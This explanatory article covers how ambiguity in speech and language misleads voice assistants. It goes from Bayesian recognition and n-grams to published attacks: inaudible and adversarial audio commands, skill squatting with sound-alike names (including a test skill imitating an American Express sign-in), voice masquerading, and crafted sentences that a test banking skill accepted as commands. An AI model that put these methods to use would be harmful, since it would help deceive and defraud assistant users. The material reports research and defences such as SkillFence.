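# How Ambiguous Speech and Sentences Mislead Speech and Language AI

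## How a spoken command becomes an action, and where it can be read in two ways

Speech and language AI is software that turns spoken or written language into something a computer can use, such as a transcript or an instruction to a device. Voice assistants are one example. *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Bispham, 2020), dates the first commercial one, Apple's Siri, to 2011, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had released their own by 2016. Language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, are another example. All these systems have to deal with ambiguity, because a stretch of sound or a string of written words often has more than one reading. Listeners choose a reading from context, mostly without noticing that there was a choice. A program also has to choose, and when its reading differs from the speaker's, it can write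 down the wrong word or carry out an action nobody asked for.

### From the microphone to the action

Suppose a cook says the name of a voice assistant and then "add leeks to my list". The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers. Until the device detects the wake word (the word or phrase that makes an assistant start listening for a command), it only holds a short stretch of the stream in memory, checks it and deletes it. In the assistants that Bispham studied, this check was the only speech processing on the device itself. The detector classifies sound as either the wake word or anything else, and developers may give it a "garbage model", a statistical description of all the words and noises it should ignore. When the device detects the wake word, it starts streaming sound to the company's servers, mainly because the remaining steps need a lot of computing power.

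On the servers, the speech recogniser turns the sound into a written transcript, and the intent classifier maps the transcript to one of the actions the system can perform. Many assistants used a format called a semantic frame for this. A frame records the general subject of the request (lists, say, rather than travel), the action the user wants (add an item) and "slots" for the particulars, here the item and the list it belongs on. A dialogue manager, in those years mostly a set of hand-written rules, then determines what to do with the completed frame, in this case adding the leeks to the list.

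In the simplest version of this arrangement, each component passes on only its result. If the recogniser writes "leaks", the intent classifier cannot check the audio. It will fill in the right action but the wrong item, and the cook may not find out until they are in the shop. The action can also be wrong when the transcript is correct. Bispham cites press reports from 2015 that Siri dialled the emergency services when users asked it to charge their phones, and finds the error hard to explain. She also cites Sarikaya's finding that errors of understanding made up the largest share of assistants' errors, and Sano's finding that people tend to repeat a command after a recognition error but are likely to give up after an error of understanding. Both findings predate today's language models, so the proportions may well have shifted.

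An audio language model, which takes sound as input directly, replaces the recogniser and the intent classifier with a single model. Meaning's *adversarial threats in speech ai*, a vendor's blog post, explains that it works on tokens, small units of input, much as a text model does, but that these tokens come from the waveform instead of written words. The system still uses a microphone and can keep a separate wake-word detector, but it no longer has to settle on a spelling before interpreting the sentence. Tone of voice, pauses and the earlier conversation can all influence the choice of word and the choice of action together.

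A drawback of this design is that it produces no intermediate transcript for anyone to inspect. A developer can ask the model to write down the words as well, but that transcript is a separate output and may not match whatever led to the action. Meaning, a vendor, says this makes attacks inside the audio signal harder to detect. It has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning seems sound, because a filter that works on transcripts has nothing to check. The design also doesn't remove the ambiguity, since "leeks" and "leaks" still sound the same.

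### The recogniser's rule

How does a recogniser arrive at one spelling and not the other? Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls the rule that his group at IBM adopted in the 1970s and that the whole field later took over. Write W for a sequence of words. The recogniser outputs the W that maximises

P(sound | W) × P(W).

An engineer wants to know P(W | sound), the probability that the speaker said the words W given the sound that reached the microphone. By Bayes' rule, this equals P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound). P(sound) is the same for every candidate W, so it doesn't affect their ranking and can be dropped.

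The acoustic model estimates P(sound | W), the probability that someone who says W would produce this particular sound. It has to allow for differences in pronunciation, since no two people pronounce a word identically. IBM's engineers cut the signal into pieces a hundredth of a second long and replaced each piece with one of 200 symbols. They then had to estimate the probability of a string of symbols given a string of words. The systems that Bispham describes typically use phonemes, the distinct sound units of a language (English has around 44), and a dictionary that lists which phonemes make up each word.

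P(W) is the probability that a speaker would say W, estimated before any sound arrives. IBM called the component that estimates it the language model, and the name is still used.

Two candidates for the cook's command are "add leeks to my list" and "add leaks to my list". They sound the same, so the acoustic model gives them the same score and only P(W) can separate them. Here P(W) means the probability of the words given what the speaker has already said. All the numbers in this table are invented.

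| What the speaker said before | Candidate W | P(sound \| W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm making soup tonight" | add leeks to my list | 0.002 | 6 in a million | 12 in a billion |
| "I'm making soup tonight" | add leaks to my list | 0.002 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| "The plumber is coming" | add leeks to my list | 0.002 | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| "The plumber is coming" | add leaks to my list | 0.002 | 4 in a million | 8 in a billion |

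The odds are six to one for "leeks" after the remark about soup and eight to one for "leaks" after the remark about the plumber, although the command sounds the same both times.

The language model can also outweigh the sound. Suppose an angler wants leeches, and the recording fits "leeches" ten times better than it fits "peaches". If "add peaches to my list" is a hundred times more common than "add leeches to my list" (invented numbers again), the rule favours "peaches" by ten to one. This is the right policy on average, because most people whose speech sounds roughly like that want peaches, but it biases the recogniser's errors towards whatever people usually say.

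### Four sources of ambiguity

Leeks and leaks are homophones, words that sound the same but differ in meaning. A second source of ambiguity is word segmentation, deciding where one word ends and the next begins. Continuous speech lacks the spaces found in print, so a listener has to supply the boundaries. Bicknell's course slides, *Introduction to N-grams*, contrast "I saw a van" with "eyes awe of an". The two phrases sound similar but divide the sounds into different words. The recogniser can choose the first because its P(W), the probability of the word sequence, is far greater.

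A word with several senses can be misinterpreted even when its spelling is certain. Bispham gives an example, from Stolk and colleagues, in which Siri took "bank" to mean a financial institution when the speaker meant a river bank. Linguists call it lexical ambiguity when one word form, written or spoken, allows more than one word or sense, so in speech the term also covers homophones. Systems of the 2010s had difficulty with such words partly because a common technique gave each word a single position in a mathematical space, calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. A word with two senses ended up at a blend of two positions. Later language models calculate a new representation of each word from the sentence around it, which helps a good deal, provided that the sentence contains a clue to the intended sense.

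Sentences can also be structurally ambiguous, meaning that the same string of words can be grouped into phrases in more than one way, with different meanings. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the example "they are flying planes". If "are flying" belongs together, some people are piloting aircraft. If "flying planes" belongs together, the speaker is identifying some objects in the sky as planes. The words are spelled the same and mean nearly the same thing in both readings. A formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building sentences, can generate the sentence either way and gives no reason to prefer one, but an engineer can attach probabilities to the rules and choose the more probable grouping.

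A perfect transcript would resolve homophones and word boundaries, but it would not show which meaning of "bank" the speaker intended, or whether "flying planes" refers to planes in flight or to the act of piloting them. A text-only language model therefore still faces these ambiguities of meaning and grammar.

Some ambiguities are temporary. The beginning of a garden-path sentence invites a reading that a later word rules out. In "while the cook ate the soup boiled over", most readers first take the soup to be what the cook ate, then reach "boiled" and find that it doesn't fit. Psychologists attribute this first reading to late closure, the tendency to attach new words to the phrase being read instead of starting a new one. The numerical counterpart to readers' surprise at "boiled" is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context.

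### Pierce's objection, and how counting got round it

People get through all this by knowing a great deal about language and the world. In 1969, the influential engineer John Pierce saw this as a reason to give up on speech recognition. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Labs, part of the American telephone company AT&T, and had supervised the team that invented the transistor. His letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* opens, "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," as quoted in slides from IEEE (2021), the engineers' professional body.

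Pierce argued that people recognise speech by guessing from a general sense of what the conversation is about, rather than sound by sound or even word by word. Furui (古井, 2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective on the letter, retells Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. The same sound reaches both, so the difference must lie in what they know. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says to it, was impossible unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

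Furui writes that Pierce's letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese company NTT restarted it. Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, says the letter also discouraged funding across the field, and complains that textbooks have since forgotten an argument that few of Pierce's critics properly answered.

IBM went ahead with speech recognition in 1972. According to Jelinek, this was partly because the company feared that customers would run out of uses for more computing power, and speech recognition was expected to use a lot of it. His group expected to have to derive P(W) from English grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist on the team, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. They counted words instead, at the suggestion of a colleague, John Cocke.

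The result was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it. IBM used n = 3, the trigram. For the cook's command this gives

P(add leeks to my list) ≈ P(add, leeks) × P(to | add, leeks) × P(my | leeks, to) × P(list | to, my).

The estimate for the last factor is the number of times "to my list" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "to my" occurs. This calculation does not use grammar or meaning.

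If "leeks to my" never occurs in the text, plain counting gives it an estimated probability of zero. The whole product is then zero, and the recogniser is bound to make an error when somebody says the phrase. IBM addressed this by taking a weighted average of three estimates: how often "my" follows "leeks to", how often it follows "to", and how often it occurs anywhere. A phrase missing from the text then still gets a small probability from its more common parts.

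The group used this model to build Tangora, a recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that ran essentially in real time by 1984. They named it after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. It was a limited form of phonetic typewriter, much narrower than the machine Pierce had called impossible. It needed separate training for each speaker, and speakers had to pause between words so that the system didn't have to work out where each word began and ended.

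A trigram model also ignores anything more than two words back. In "the plumber is coming, add leaks to my list", the word "plumber" stands four places before "leaks", so the model gives "leaks" the same probability as it would if a chef were coming. It therefore cannot produce the reversal in the table above. Chomsky made the general form of this objection in the 1950s. Church grants that it is correct but defends n-grams on practical grounds, arguing that attempts to capture the rarer long-distance connections tended to fix a few unusual cases and break more, while most of what a recogniser needs lies within a few words.

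Neural networks have since replaced n-gram counts, first in forms that carry information forward from earlier words, and later in large language models. Bispham reports that in 2016 Microsoft matched professional human transcribers on a standard collection of recorded conversations, with a word error rate of 5.9 per cent. One collection does not cover every accent or noisy setting, but the result shows that Pierce's "impossible" was wrong in practice. His reason has held up better, because every advance described here came from a better P(W), that is, from giving the machine more knowledge of the language. He did not foresee how much of that knowledge could be gained by counting.

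### Accidents and attacks

In another of Bispham's examples, Siri accidentally misread a question about a gambling problem and gave directions to a casino. An attack uses the same kind of misreading, and may involve the same components, but the attacker picks the input because the system will misread it. A recogniser that misreads one phrase in a thousand would work well in a home, but an attacker who can test ten thousand phrases in advance can expect to find ten that it misreads, and needs only one. Error rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to safety against an attacker.

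Making assistants usable also leaves them more exposed to attack, because they have to accept many phrasings and voices, whereas computer security starts from distrust of user input. Systems generally refuse to act when their confidence is below some threshold. But the language model, which corrects the recogniser's errors when a speaker is cooperating, can also help an attacker. Bispham points out that once the recogniser has mistaken an odd sound for the first word of a common command, the remaining words of that command become more probable.

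*A taxonomy of attacks via the speech interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) introduced a classification of such attacks, which the thesis develops. It sorts them by what a person in the room would perceive, on the reasoning that human perception stays the same while technical weaknesses change. Its main division is between overt attacks, which use ordinary commands, and covert attacks, which disguise them. *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith) explains that an overt attack depends on the owner being absent or distracted, while a covert one can succeed with the owner sitting beside the device.

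| Category | What a person perceives | Weak point in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech (overt) | An ordinary command, from someone with no right to give it | Anyone within range can speak to the device |
| Silence (covert) | Nothing | Microphone |
| Noise (covert) | Meaningless noise | Speech recogniser |
| Music (covert) | Music | Speech recogniser |
| Nonsense (covert) | Sounds of the language that convey no meaning | Speech recogniser or intent classifier |
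| Missense (covert) | Speech about something else | Speech recogniser or intent classifier |

Triggering a device with plain speech takes no technical skill. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement included a spoken command that set off Google Home devices in viewers' houses. In a silent attack, Zhang and colleagues got devices to act on commands played at frequencies above human hearing. In a noise attack, Carlini and colleagues distorted commands until listeners could not make them out, but Google's assistant at the time still acted on them. Most of the noise, music and missense attacks that Bispham reviews use adversarial audio, meaning recordings deliberately altered so that a speech system extracts words people do not hear.

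Bispham coined the term "missense", which covers two different events. In one, the recogniser transcribes words that nobody in the room heard. In the other, the transcript is accurate but the intent classifier matches it to the wrong action. Her experiments with banking commands on Amazon's Alexa explored this second case. The distinction is less clear for an audio language model, which has no separate transcript. The right-hand column of the table would need redrawing for such a model, but the categories would still apply.

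Bispham claims that every attack falls into exactly one of the six. I

n one case that she discusses herself, the answer depends on who is listening. A command hidden in foreign speech counts as missense for a listener who understands the language and as nonsense for one who does not, so the same recording can change category when a different person walks into the room.

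## Sound-alike app names on Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant

A speech recogniser that writes "leaks" for "leeks" gets one item on a shopping list wrong. The same kind of mistake in an app's name can do more harm, because the assistant then passes the rest of the conversation to a different company. In the 2010s, Amazon and Google both let outside developers build apps for their assistants, which Amazon calls skills and Google called actions.

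### Opening an app by saying its name

To open a skill, a user says the wake word, a trigger phrase such as "open" or "ask", and the name the developer registered, as in "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride". Amazon's servers then find the skill whose name fits the transcript and forward the text to the developer's server, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018).

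On a phone, people usually choose an app once, from a page that shows a logo and a developer's name. Alexa was similar until April 2017, when Amazon stopped requiring customers to enable a skill before using it (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018, *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*). Customers could then open any skill in the store by saying its name, and by the end of the year the store had about 25,000 skills.

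Amazon also allowed several skills to share a name, and Zhang and colleagues counted 66 called "cat facts". Google rejected duplicate names but could still accept two that were spelled differently and pronounced the same. If one app is called "sail" and another "sale", the recogniser has very little context to tell them apart when a user says only the name, so the platform may open the wrong one.

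Kumar and colleagues used the term "skill squatting" for deliberately registering a name because Alexa tends to confuse it with another. Zhang and colleagues independently called it "voice squatting". Both terms allude to typosquatting, which means registering misspelled web addresses. Unlike typosquatting, which relies on typing mistakes, skill squatting can catch people who say the correct name.

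### Which words Alexa got wrong

An error is useful to a squatter only if it recurs, so Kumar and colleagues looked for errors that did. Amazon did not offer transcription as a service, so the researchers wrote a skill that returned whatever text Alexa sent it. They then sent Alexa recordings that linguists had collected for the Nationwide Speech Project at Ohio State University. Sixty Americans, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions, had read out 188 words one at a time, which gave 11,460 recordings. Alexa sometimes returned different transcripts for the same file, so the researchers sent each recording 50 times, all within one day in January 2018.

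Of the 572,319 transcripts returned, 68.9 per cent were correct. This is far below Microsoft's result on recorded conversations, but a single word lacks the context that a conversation supplies. Alexa never transcribed "main" correctly, for example, and usually returned "Maine", which sounds the same.

Accuracy varied widely from word to word. Alexa always recognised "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" but never "bean", "calm" or "coal". Accuracy tended to be worst for one-syllable words, which give a recogniser less sound to analyse.

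Some errors were frequent but unpredictable. Alexa misheard "unadvised" every time, but in 147 different ways, including "hundred biased", so a squatter who registered one of them would catch few people. Alexa also misheard "boil" every time, but 94.3 per cent of those errors were "Boyle". Kumar and colleagues treated an error as systematic if Alexa got the word wrong more than half the time and a single wrong answer made up more than half of the errors. Twenty-four of the 188 words (12.8 per cent) met both conditions, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 12.7 per cent of the errors.

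The percentages for the causes are shares of those 24 words.

| Cause | Words | Share of the 24 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | 8 | 33.3% | sail → sale, sell → cell, boil → Boyle |
| One phoneme (sound unit) different | 10 | 41.7% | coal → call, wet → what, luck → lock |
| Compound word split in two | 2 | 8.3% | outdoors → out doors |
| Misspelling by Alexa | 1 | 4.2% | preferably → preferrably |
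| No explanation found | 3 | 12.5% | mill → no, full → four, earthy → Fi |

The first row means that homophones account for eight words, not for a third of Alexa's errors. Kumar and colleagues don't report what share of all the errors came from homophones.

In many of these errors, the recogniser output what people usually say, as its rule would lead one to expect. People say "call", "time", "what" and "louder" to smart speakers, probably far more often than "coal", "dime", "wet" and "loud". Five of the eight homophone errors were proper names, such as Maine, perhaps because people often ask assistants about places and musicians. This is a guess, since the researchers could not inspect Alexa's model.

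### From the wrong word to the wrong app

Alexa could in principle open the right app even after transcribing its name wrongly, because it chooses among names that developers have registered. To test whether it did, Kumar and colleagues randomly split their speakers into two groups of 30. In one group's recordings, they found 27 words that Alexa systematically transcribed wrongly. For each word, they built a pair of skills, such as Coal and Call, and used the other group's recordings to request the intended one, in this case Coal. They kept all the skills in Amazon's developer environment so that customers could not open them by accident.

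The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 names, or 92.6 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 91.7). With up to 30 speakers and five attempts each, even a name that rarely opened the wrong skill could be counted, so the rates for individual names are more informative. Requests for Coal, Lung and Sell opened the wrong skill every time. The rate was above half for 18 of the 27 names, but only 3.1 per cent for Main.

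Two pairs never produced the error. When Alexa misrecognised "loud" as "louder", it turned up the volume instead of opening a skill, because "louder" is a built-in command. Asking for Boil never opened Boyle, even though Alexa had usually transcribed "boil" as "Boyle". Kumar and colleagues found no clear explanation for this.

The test words came from a list made for studying accents, and only 31 skill names in the store contained any of the 24 problem words. To reach more names, Kumar and colleagues worked out which phonemes Alexa tended to confuse and used this to predict errors for 12,869 other words. The predictions were correct for 3,606 of them, a little over a quarter. Using the same method, they picked out 381 pairs of existing skills with confusable names and estimated that 72.5 per cent of all skill names in the store could in theory have an impostor. They had no recordings to check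 this estimate, and since most of the predictions for ordinary words had failed, the true share was probably a good deal lower.

One of the 381 pairs was Phish Geek, about the rock band Phish, and Fish Geek, about fish. A reviewer of Phish Geek complained that it told them things like "Some fish have fangs!" There is no sign that the developer of Fish Geek intended this, but a deliberate version could do much more damage. In a later account of the work, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) describe a test skill whose name Alexa confused with that of the American Express skill. The test skill showed a sign-in page that looked nearly identical to the real one. In a real attack, a customer who entered a password there would have given it to the attacker.

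### Errors that differ by accent and gender

Alexa transcribed women's recordings correctly 71.9 per cent of the time and men's 66.6 per cent. A 2007 report from the American Roentgen Ray Society, which Kumar and colleagues cite, found more errors with women's dictation, so the direction of the gap seems to depend on the system. Alexa's accuracy also varied between dialect regions far more than chance would explain.

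The researchers then asked whether a squatter could aim at one group of speakers, and called this spear skill squatting. They found 11 errors that were systematic in only one region and 12 that were systematic for only one gender. They built skills for these too and compared how often the wrong one opened for the group and for speakers in general. A few of the results:

| Name asked for → skill opened | Group | Rate in the group | Rate overall |
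|---|---|---|---|
| Fade → Feed | Mid-Atlantic | 59.0% | 14.7% |
| Pin → Pen | Midland | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Dock → Doc | West | 97.4% | 81.6% |
| Full → Four | Men | 51.1% | 11.8% |
| Rip → Rap | Women | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Lull → Lol | Men | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 11 regional errors and 10 of the 12 gender errors. Kumar and colleagues report these shares as success rates of 72.7 and 83.3 per cent, but a targeted person's chance of reaching the wrong skill can be much lower. It was about one in four for Pin and Pen, which count as a success. The targeting is also imprecise, since Rip opened Rap for two-thirds of all speakers. The regional rates are based on only ten speakers from each region.

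The same unevenness can harm people even when there is no attacker. A developer who tests an app's name only in their own accent may never discover that it fails for customers with a different regional accent.

### "Capital one please"

Zhang and colleagues studied Google's assistant as well as Amazon's. In their example, a skill registered as "Capital won" might receive requests meant for the bank Capital One, because the two names sound the same.

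The researchers tested this kind of confusion on 100 randomly chosen apps from each store. Five people read out commands to open the apps. On average, Alexa misrecognised the names of 31 of the 100 apps, and Google Assistant misrecognised 6. The researchers then picked five of the vulnerable apps for each person and gave test apps the names the recogniser had wrongly produced. More than half of these test apps opened every time. In a separate test with synthetic voices, a request for "rent Europe" opened an app called "read your app".

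They also found that Alexa could open the wrong skill even when it recognized every word correctly, because it chose the longest registered name that fitted a command. This rule kept a request for "funny cat facts" from opening plain "cat facts", but it also meant that a customer who said "open capital one please" could open a skill called "capital one please", if anybody had registered one. The ambiguity is structural, since "please" can belong either to the name or to the request. A person would hardly notice the first reading, because no bank has a name like that, but Alexa's rule always selected it when such a skill existed.

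Zhang and colleagues tested impostor apps that added a word to the names of ten real apps from each store. On Alexa, impostors with "please", "the" or "app" opened in place of all ten real apps, and those with "my" in place of seven. On Google Assistant, impostors with "app" worked, but those with the other words did not. Google seems to have filtered those words by spelling, because respelled versions of "my" and "please" worked.

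In a survey, 64 per cent of 105 Amazon Echo owners and 55 per cent of 51 Google Home owners said they would use "please" when opening an app called Sleep Sounds. Only about one in seven chose the command with no added words. Respondents picked from a list of phrasings, which may have inflated these figures, but a squatter can succeed even if most people don't say "please". About 28 per cent also said they had at some time opened an app unintentionally.

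Zhang and colleagues registered apps with names such as "smart gap", close to the existing "smart cap", and, on Google, "walk log", close to "work log". They did not register any of the Capital One names. They also published four skills whose names resembled or copied "sleep sounds", the spoken name of the most reviewed skill in Amazon's store. All of these apps passed the companies' checks. The four sleep skills played sleep sounds and collected no private information. A fifth skill, "incredible fast sleep", served as a control because its name was unlike any other.

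Over three weeks, 325 people used "sleep sounds please", against 200 for the control. They also behaved as though many of them had come to the wrong place. They quit immediately 0.61 times per person, compared with 0.06 for the control, and made twice as many requests that the skill could not handle. Across the sleep skills, more than a fifth of such requests were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. (The preprint's introduction reports larger totals, 2,699 users and 21,308 commands in a month.)

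This is good evidence that Alexa misdirected some real customers, but it doesn't show how often. "Sleep sounds" is a description as well as a name, so some of those 325 people may have been happy with any app that played sleep sounds. Nobody asked them what they meant.

Users can find it hard to tell that they have opened the wrong app. Zhang and colleagues point out that an app could pretend to close or hand over to another app while continuing to collect what the user said. They called this voice masquerading but didn't carry it out on customers. Of the 9,582 requests their published skills received, 52 were attempts to switch to another skill and 485 were attempts to stop. A dishonest developer could have faked the switch or exit in any of these cases.

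### Were the similar names malicious?

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 19,670 third-party skills in Amazon's store and found 3,718 whose names were pronounced the same as another skill's. The number fell to 531 when they excluded names with identical spellings, so most of the confusion came from Amazon allowing skills to share a name. A few names do look deliberately confusing, such as "me a dog fact", which makes little sense except as the end of "tell me a dog fact", a natural way to ask for a popular skill called "dog fact".

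A larger survey, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021), reached a more reassuring conclusion. It collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries and looked for similar names in the American store, the largest. Software found 338 pairs of very similar names, and a manual check reduced these to 85 possible cases of squatting. Of these, 32 were homophones or near-homophones, 29 were spelling variants, 18 differed in punctuation and 6 in spacing.

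Lentzsch and colleagues found no systematic malicious abuse among them. In several cases the same developer owned both names, such as "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", probably to make sure one of them would open. The researchers add that Amazon may have introduced countermeasures by then, possibly because of the earlier studies.

Their result is strong evidence that squatters had not overrun the store, but the method had gaps. The software kept only names that were almost identical, so it would have missed one with an extra "please" or "me a". A developer can also change what a skill does after Amazon has approved it, because the code runs on the developer's own server. Lentzsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a trip planner that began asking for phone numbers after approval. A skill that looked harmless in January 2020 could therefore have become harmful later.

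The researchers also tested whether similar names competed with each other in 36 pairs. In 28 pairs, Alexa opened the same skill whichever name they played, and in the other eight it opened neither. It generally favoured standard spellings, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts", so it would usually not open an impostor with an unusual spelling. The apps most at risk are those whose own names have unusual spellings, such as Phish Geek.

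Identical names were far more common than similar ones. In the American store, 9,948 skills shared a name with at least one other. When Lentzsch and colleagues compared pairs of skills with the same name, Alexa was much more likely to open the one with more customer ratings. Alexa's choice may itself lead to more ratings, since the skill it opens appears in the customer's app, where it is easy to rate. The researchers also published two skills under one name, and Alexa opened the newer one. After twelve volunteers rated the older one, Alexa still opened the newer one.

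### SkillFence

One remedy is to refuse any name that sounds like an existing one, and Kumar and colleagues recommended a check of this kind. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with this approach. Thousands of skills already shared names, often for legitimate reasons, and it was unclear which of them Amazon should remove. A strict rule would also favor whoever registered first, so a stranger could claim a company's name and demand money for it.

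Human reviewers were not a reliable safeguard either. Hooda and colleagues submitted a skill called PhitBit for approval but never released it to customers. Amazon's reviewers once told them the skill didn't work, because the reviewers' spoken request had opened the real Fitbit skill. On a later submission, the request opened PhitBit, and Amazon approved the skill.

SkillFence is a browser extension that tries to predict which company a customer will mean when they ask for an app. The app's name alone may not make this clear, so SkillFence checks the customer's browsing history and list of Android apps, both of which stay in the browser. The idea is that someone who regularly visits Fitbit's website probably wants Fitbit's app.

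An impostor can copy nearly everything on the genuine Fitbit skill's store page, including Fitbit's web address. To find the genuine skill, SkillFence therefore looks for a link from the company's own website to the skill's page in Amazon's store, which an impostor cannot add. The extension then enables the genuine skill in the customer's Amazon account and disables those that sound similar. In a test with 106 pairs of similar names and synthetic speech, Alexa opened the wrong skill 30 times in its default state and never after this adjustment.

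Hooda and colleagues evaluated the whole SkillFence system with data from 116 Alexa users. They report that it secured 90.83 per cent of the skills a user needed, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83 per cent. The remaining 9.17 per cent is the false rejection rate, the chance that SkillFence disables a skill the user wants. False acceptance means failing to disable a squatting skill. For this calculation, they counted every unused skill as squatting if its name was close enough to that of a used skill. Most of these were presumably innocent, so 19.83 per cent is not the rate at which attacks would succeed.

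A looser cut-off for "close enough" disables more potential impostors, but also more skills that the customer may want, and it lengthens the set-up, which already took about an hour. When the researchers played requests for all the skills that the participants used, SkillFence raised the number of correct openings from 194 to 251 and cut wrong openings from 23 to 6.

These results depend on links that few companies had provided. Of the 3,659 skills that connect to a customer's account with another service, only 474 had a link from the company's website. Of the 162 skills in the participants' data, 72 had no such link, so the researchers verified those skills and added them by hand. An ordinary customer in 2022 would probably have been protected on fewer skills.

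### Choosing a service on Alexa+

Google closed its platform for third-party conversational apps on Assistant in 2023, so the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested there no longer apply in that form. Amazon has changed how its assistant finds a service. Alexa+, announced in February 2025, uses large language models. OODA Loop's *Amazon says that Alexa+ is 'model agnostic'* describes its "experts", components that operate services from Amazon and other companies.

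Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*, a developer page updated in July 2026, describes the new method, which doesn't require customers to remember a brand or a special phrase. If a customer asks for Thai restaurants that deliver, Alexa+ looks for services that can handle the request. According to Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*, only selected partners can currently build these services. Amazon's *Policy Requirements* also restrict developers to brands they own or have documented permission to use.

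These changes should make squatting much harder. A request for Thai food contains no company name to misrecognise, and a stranger can no longer just register a name and wait. Customers can also link the accounts they hold with companies to Alexa+, which could give Amazon direct evidence of the kind SkillFence had to infer from browsing history.

The platform still has to guess, and in one respect it has more to guess, because if five companies deliver Thai food, the customer's words fit all five. A wrong choice among approved partners is less dangerous than a fake bank, but the customer could still end up ordering from a company they would not have picked. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* require that customers always know what they are committing to, which should limit the harm if developers follow them.

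People who want a particular company will also keep saying its name, and names can still be confused. My Media's *Alexa+ Certified (Jan 2026)* (2026), a help page for a music app, advises customers to add the word "skill" to their request because the app's short name can clash with other services. One developer's advice is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) told developers that customers who stayed on the original Alexa would keep access to all their skills, and those customers still open skills by name.

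## Unrelated sentences accepted as banking commands

After Alexa opens the right skill, the skill still has to work out which of its actions the customer wants. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, tested this step in 2019 with a skill for an invented bank. The skill responded to "What is a currant" as if they had asked for an account balance.

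Bispham calls this a missense attack. It mainly targets the intent classifier, and she knew of no earlier missense attack that did so on a voice assistant. *Black-Box Attacks via the Speech Interface Using Linguistically Crafted Input* (Bispham, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a black-box attack, meaning that an attacker only has to observe how the system responds, without knowing how it works inside.

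### How a skill generalises from examples

A bank cannot list every way a customer might ask for a balance. The developer of a skill therefore gives Amazon some sample utterances for each action, such as "what is my current balance", and Amazon's software builds a classifier from them. Bispham, citing a 2017 account of Alexa's design, describes a fixed part that guarantees the samples work and a statistical part that estimates which action any other sentence fits best.

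A classifier can use both individual words and sentence form to identify a banking command. Customers who say "balance" to a bank usually want to know theirs. "How much ... do I have" is a question about a quantity the speaker owns, while "pay my ..." is an order. A classifier that uses both kinds of evidence can handle "how much cash do I have" even if no sample contains "cash", which is what the bank wants. But it may also accept the same question about something unrelated to banking.

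A toy classifier, much simpler than Amazon's, illustrates the problem. It has three actions: give the balance, list recent transactions and pay a bill. Each clue in a sentence adds points to an action's score, and the classifier then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(action) = e^(score of that action) / (sum of e^(score) over all three actions).

In an example with invented numbers, "what is" adds 1 point to the balance action, "current" adds 2 and "balance" adds 3, and none of them adds points to the other two actions.

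| Transcript | Score for balance | Scores for the other two | Probability of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is my current balance | 6 | 0 and 0 | 99.5% |
| what is a current | 3 | 0 and 0 | 90.9% |
| hedgehogs | 0 | 0 and 0 | 33.3% |

The middle row is "What is a currant" after the recogniser has replaced "currant" with its homophone "current". The classifier gives the balance action 91 per cent because it divides all the probability among three banking actions, leaving none for questions about fruit. The 91 per cent therefore means only that the balance action is a much better match than the other two.

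The toy classifier has no evidence for classifying "hedgehogs", but if it has to choose an action, it will still choose one. Bispham's skill did the same when she said "hedgehogs", matching the word to one of its banking actions. Amazon offered developers an optional setting, the FallbackIntent, which rejects a sentence if no action fits it with enough confidence. With this setting on, the skill rejected "hedgehogs". A cut-off of 70 per cent would make the toy classifier reject the word too, but the classifier would still accept the currant example.

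### Target Bank

Bispham called her skill Target Bank and modelled it on a real Capital One skill that let customers check a balance, track their spending and pay a bill. She supplied eight sample utterances for each action, turned on the fallback setting and tested the skill in Amazon's developer environment, without ever releasing it to customers.

She made her test sentences by hand, using two methods. Word substitution replaces a word in a genuine command with an unrelated one. Word transplant reuses words from the command in a new sentence, where they have a different sense. The 2019 study gives six sentences that the skill accepted and two that it rejected.

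| Sentence | Sample it was based on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How much ice-cream do I have | How much money do I have | Balance |
| How much dough do I have | How much money do I have | Balance |
| What is a currant | What is my current balance | Balance |
| What is a three phase current balance protection relay | What is my current balance | Balance |
| I have spent my life doing this | What have I spent this month | Recent transactions |
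| She didn't clear off on my account | Clear my account | Bill payment |
| I lost my balance on the bank | What is my bank balance | Rejected |
| The bill was passed | Pay my bill | Rejected |

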